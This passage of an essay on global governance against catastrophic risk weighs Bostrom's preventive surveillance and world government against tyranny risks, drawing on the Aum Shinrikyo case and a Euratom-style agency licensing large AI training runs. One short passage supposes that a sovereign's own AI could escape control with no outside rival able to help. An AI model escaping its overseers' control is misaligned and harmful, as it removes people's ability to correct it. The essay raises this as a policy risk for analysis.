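Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, no other country would remain as an example of a better way to live, or as a refuge for dissidents, who can sometimes flee a national tyranny.

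A small yearly chance of permanent tyranny adds up over time, just as a small yearly chance of catastrophe does. If a world government had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny that nobody could remove, the chance over a century would be 39 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, but anyone who wants a sovereign because a single pandemic would be intolerable has to take this risk seriously too.

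Bostrom doubts that governments could build such a system in time if they waited for a danger to appear, since they might have only hours or days. They could instead build it beforehand and leave it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to turn the key. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That is plausible, since frightened governments often overreach, but it assumes that the careful people who built the system would stay in charge of it.

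Nielsen looks for a solution that would keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions, and suggests "provably beneficial surveillance". So far this is an idea for research, with no working design.

A world government's mistakes would also spread further. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, there would be about 830,000 innocent prisoners worldwide. In the Aum case, people outside the Japanese government helped correct its mistakes. Olson, an American weapons expert, warned in a Japanese magazine in January 1995 that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable to gas, and US Senate staff investigated what had gone wrong. Under a world government, there would be no foreign legislature to investigate.

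Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, argues in *Tokyo subway attack responses 'eroded freedoms'* (2012) that a campaign against cults by the media and right-wing politicians after the attack damaged religious freedom in Japan. The Public Security Investigation Agency tried to dissolve Aum under a 1952 law designed for use against communists. Hughes reports that many saw this as an attempt to justify the agency's existence after the Cold War. A separate commission refused to apply the law in 1997. A world government could also have such commissions and courts, but if they failed, people would have no other government to turn to.

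A sovereign that policed AI would probably also hold the most powerful AI. It would need very capable systems to test other people's models and search for hidden ones, and it might forbid everyone else to build anything as strong. Hobbes thought that living under a bad sovereign was still better than civil war. John Locke replied in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that it would be foolish to escape from polecats and foxes by submitting to a lion. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. AI systems could take over much of that work, which would make Locke's objection stronger.

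The sovereign's own AI could also escape control. Without rivals, the sovereign would have less reason to rush, but if it still made a mistake, nobody outside would have a system strong enough to help.

### An agency for large training runs

States could give an international body real power over one dangerous activity and keep their other powers. Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, already works this way. Its inspectors can enter private nuclear plants, and the European Commission can punish a company directly, even by putting it under outside management. In 1990 the Commission did this temporarily to a German fuel company that had mistakenly sent enriched uranium to the United States. Euratom is not a sovereign, because its members keep their own police and armies and can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

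An AI agency could have similar powers over training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. It could license them, inspect the data centres and order a company to stop, without asking the host government each time. This would reach perhaps five to ten companies, including those whose governments are unwilling to restrain them. If a company resisted, however, the agency would depend on national police to carry out its orders, so it would not be a global sovereign and a great power could defy it. Its powers would not cover a group like Aum.

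In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A country ahead in AI might ask for similar terms and be rejected too.

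Better algorithms would also make it hard to keep the agency's powers limited, because developing dangerous abilities would take fewer chips each year. An agency that could lower its own threshold would end up inspecting small offices and private homes, with much of the reach of a sovereign. If it needed its members' consent for each reduction, it would stay limited, but it might no longer detect dangerous developers once they could work without large training runs.
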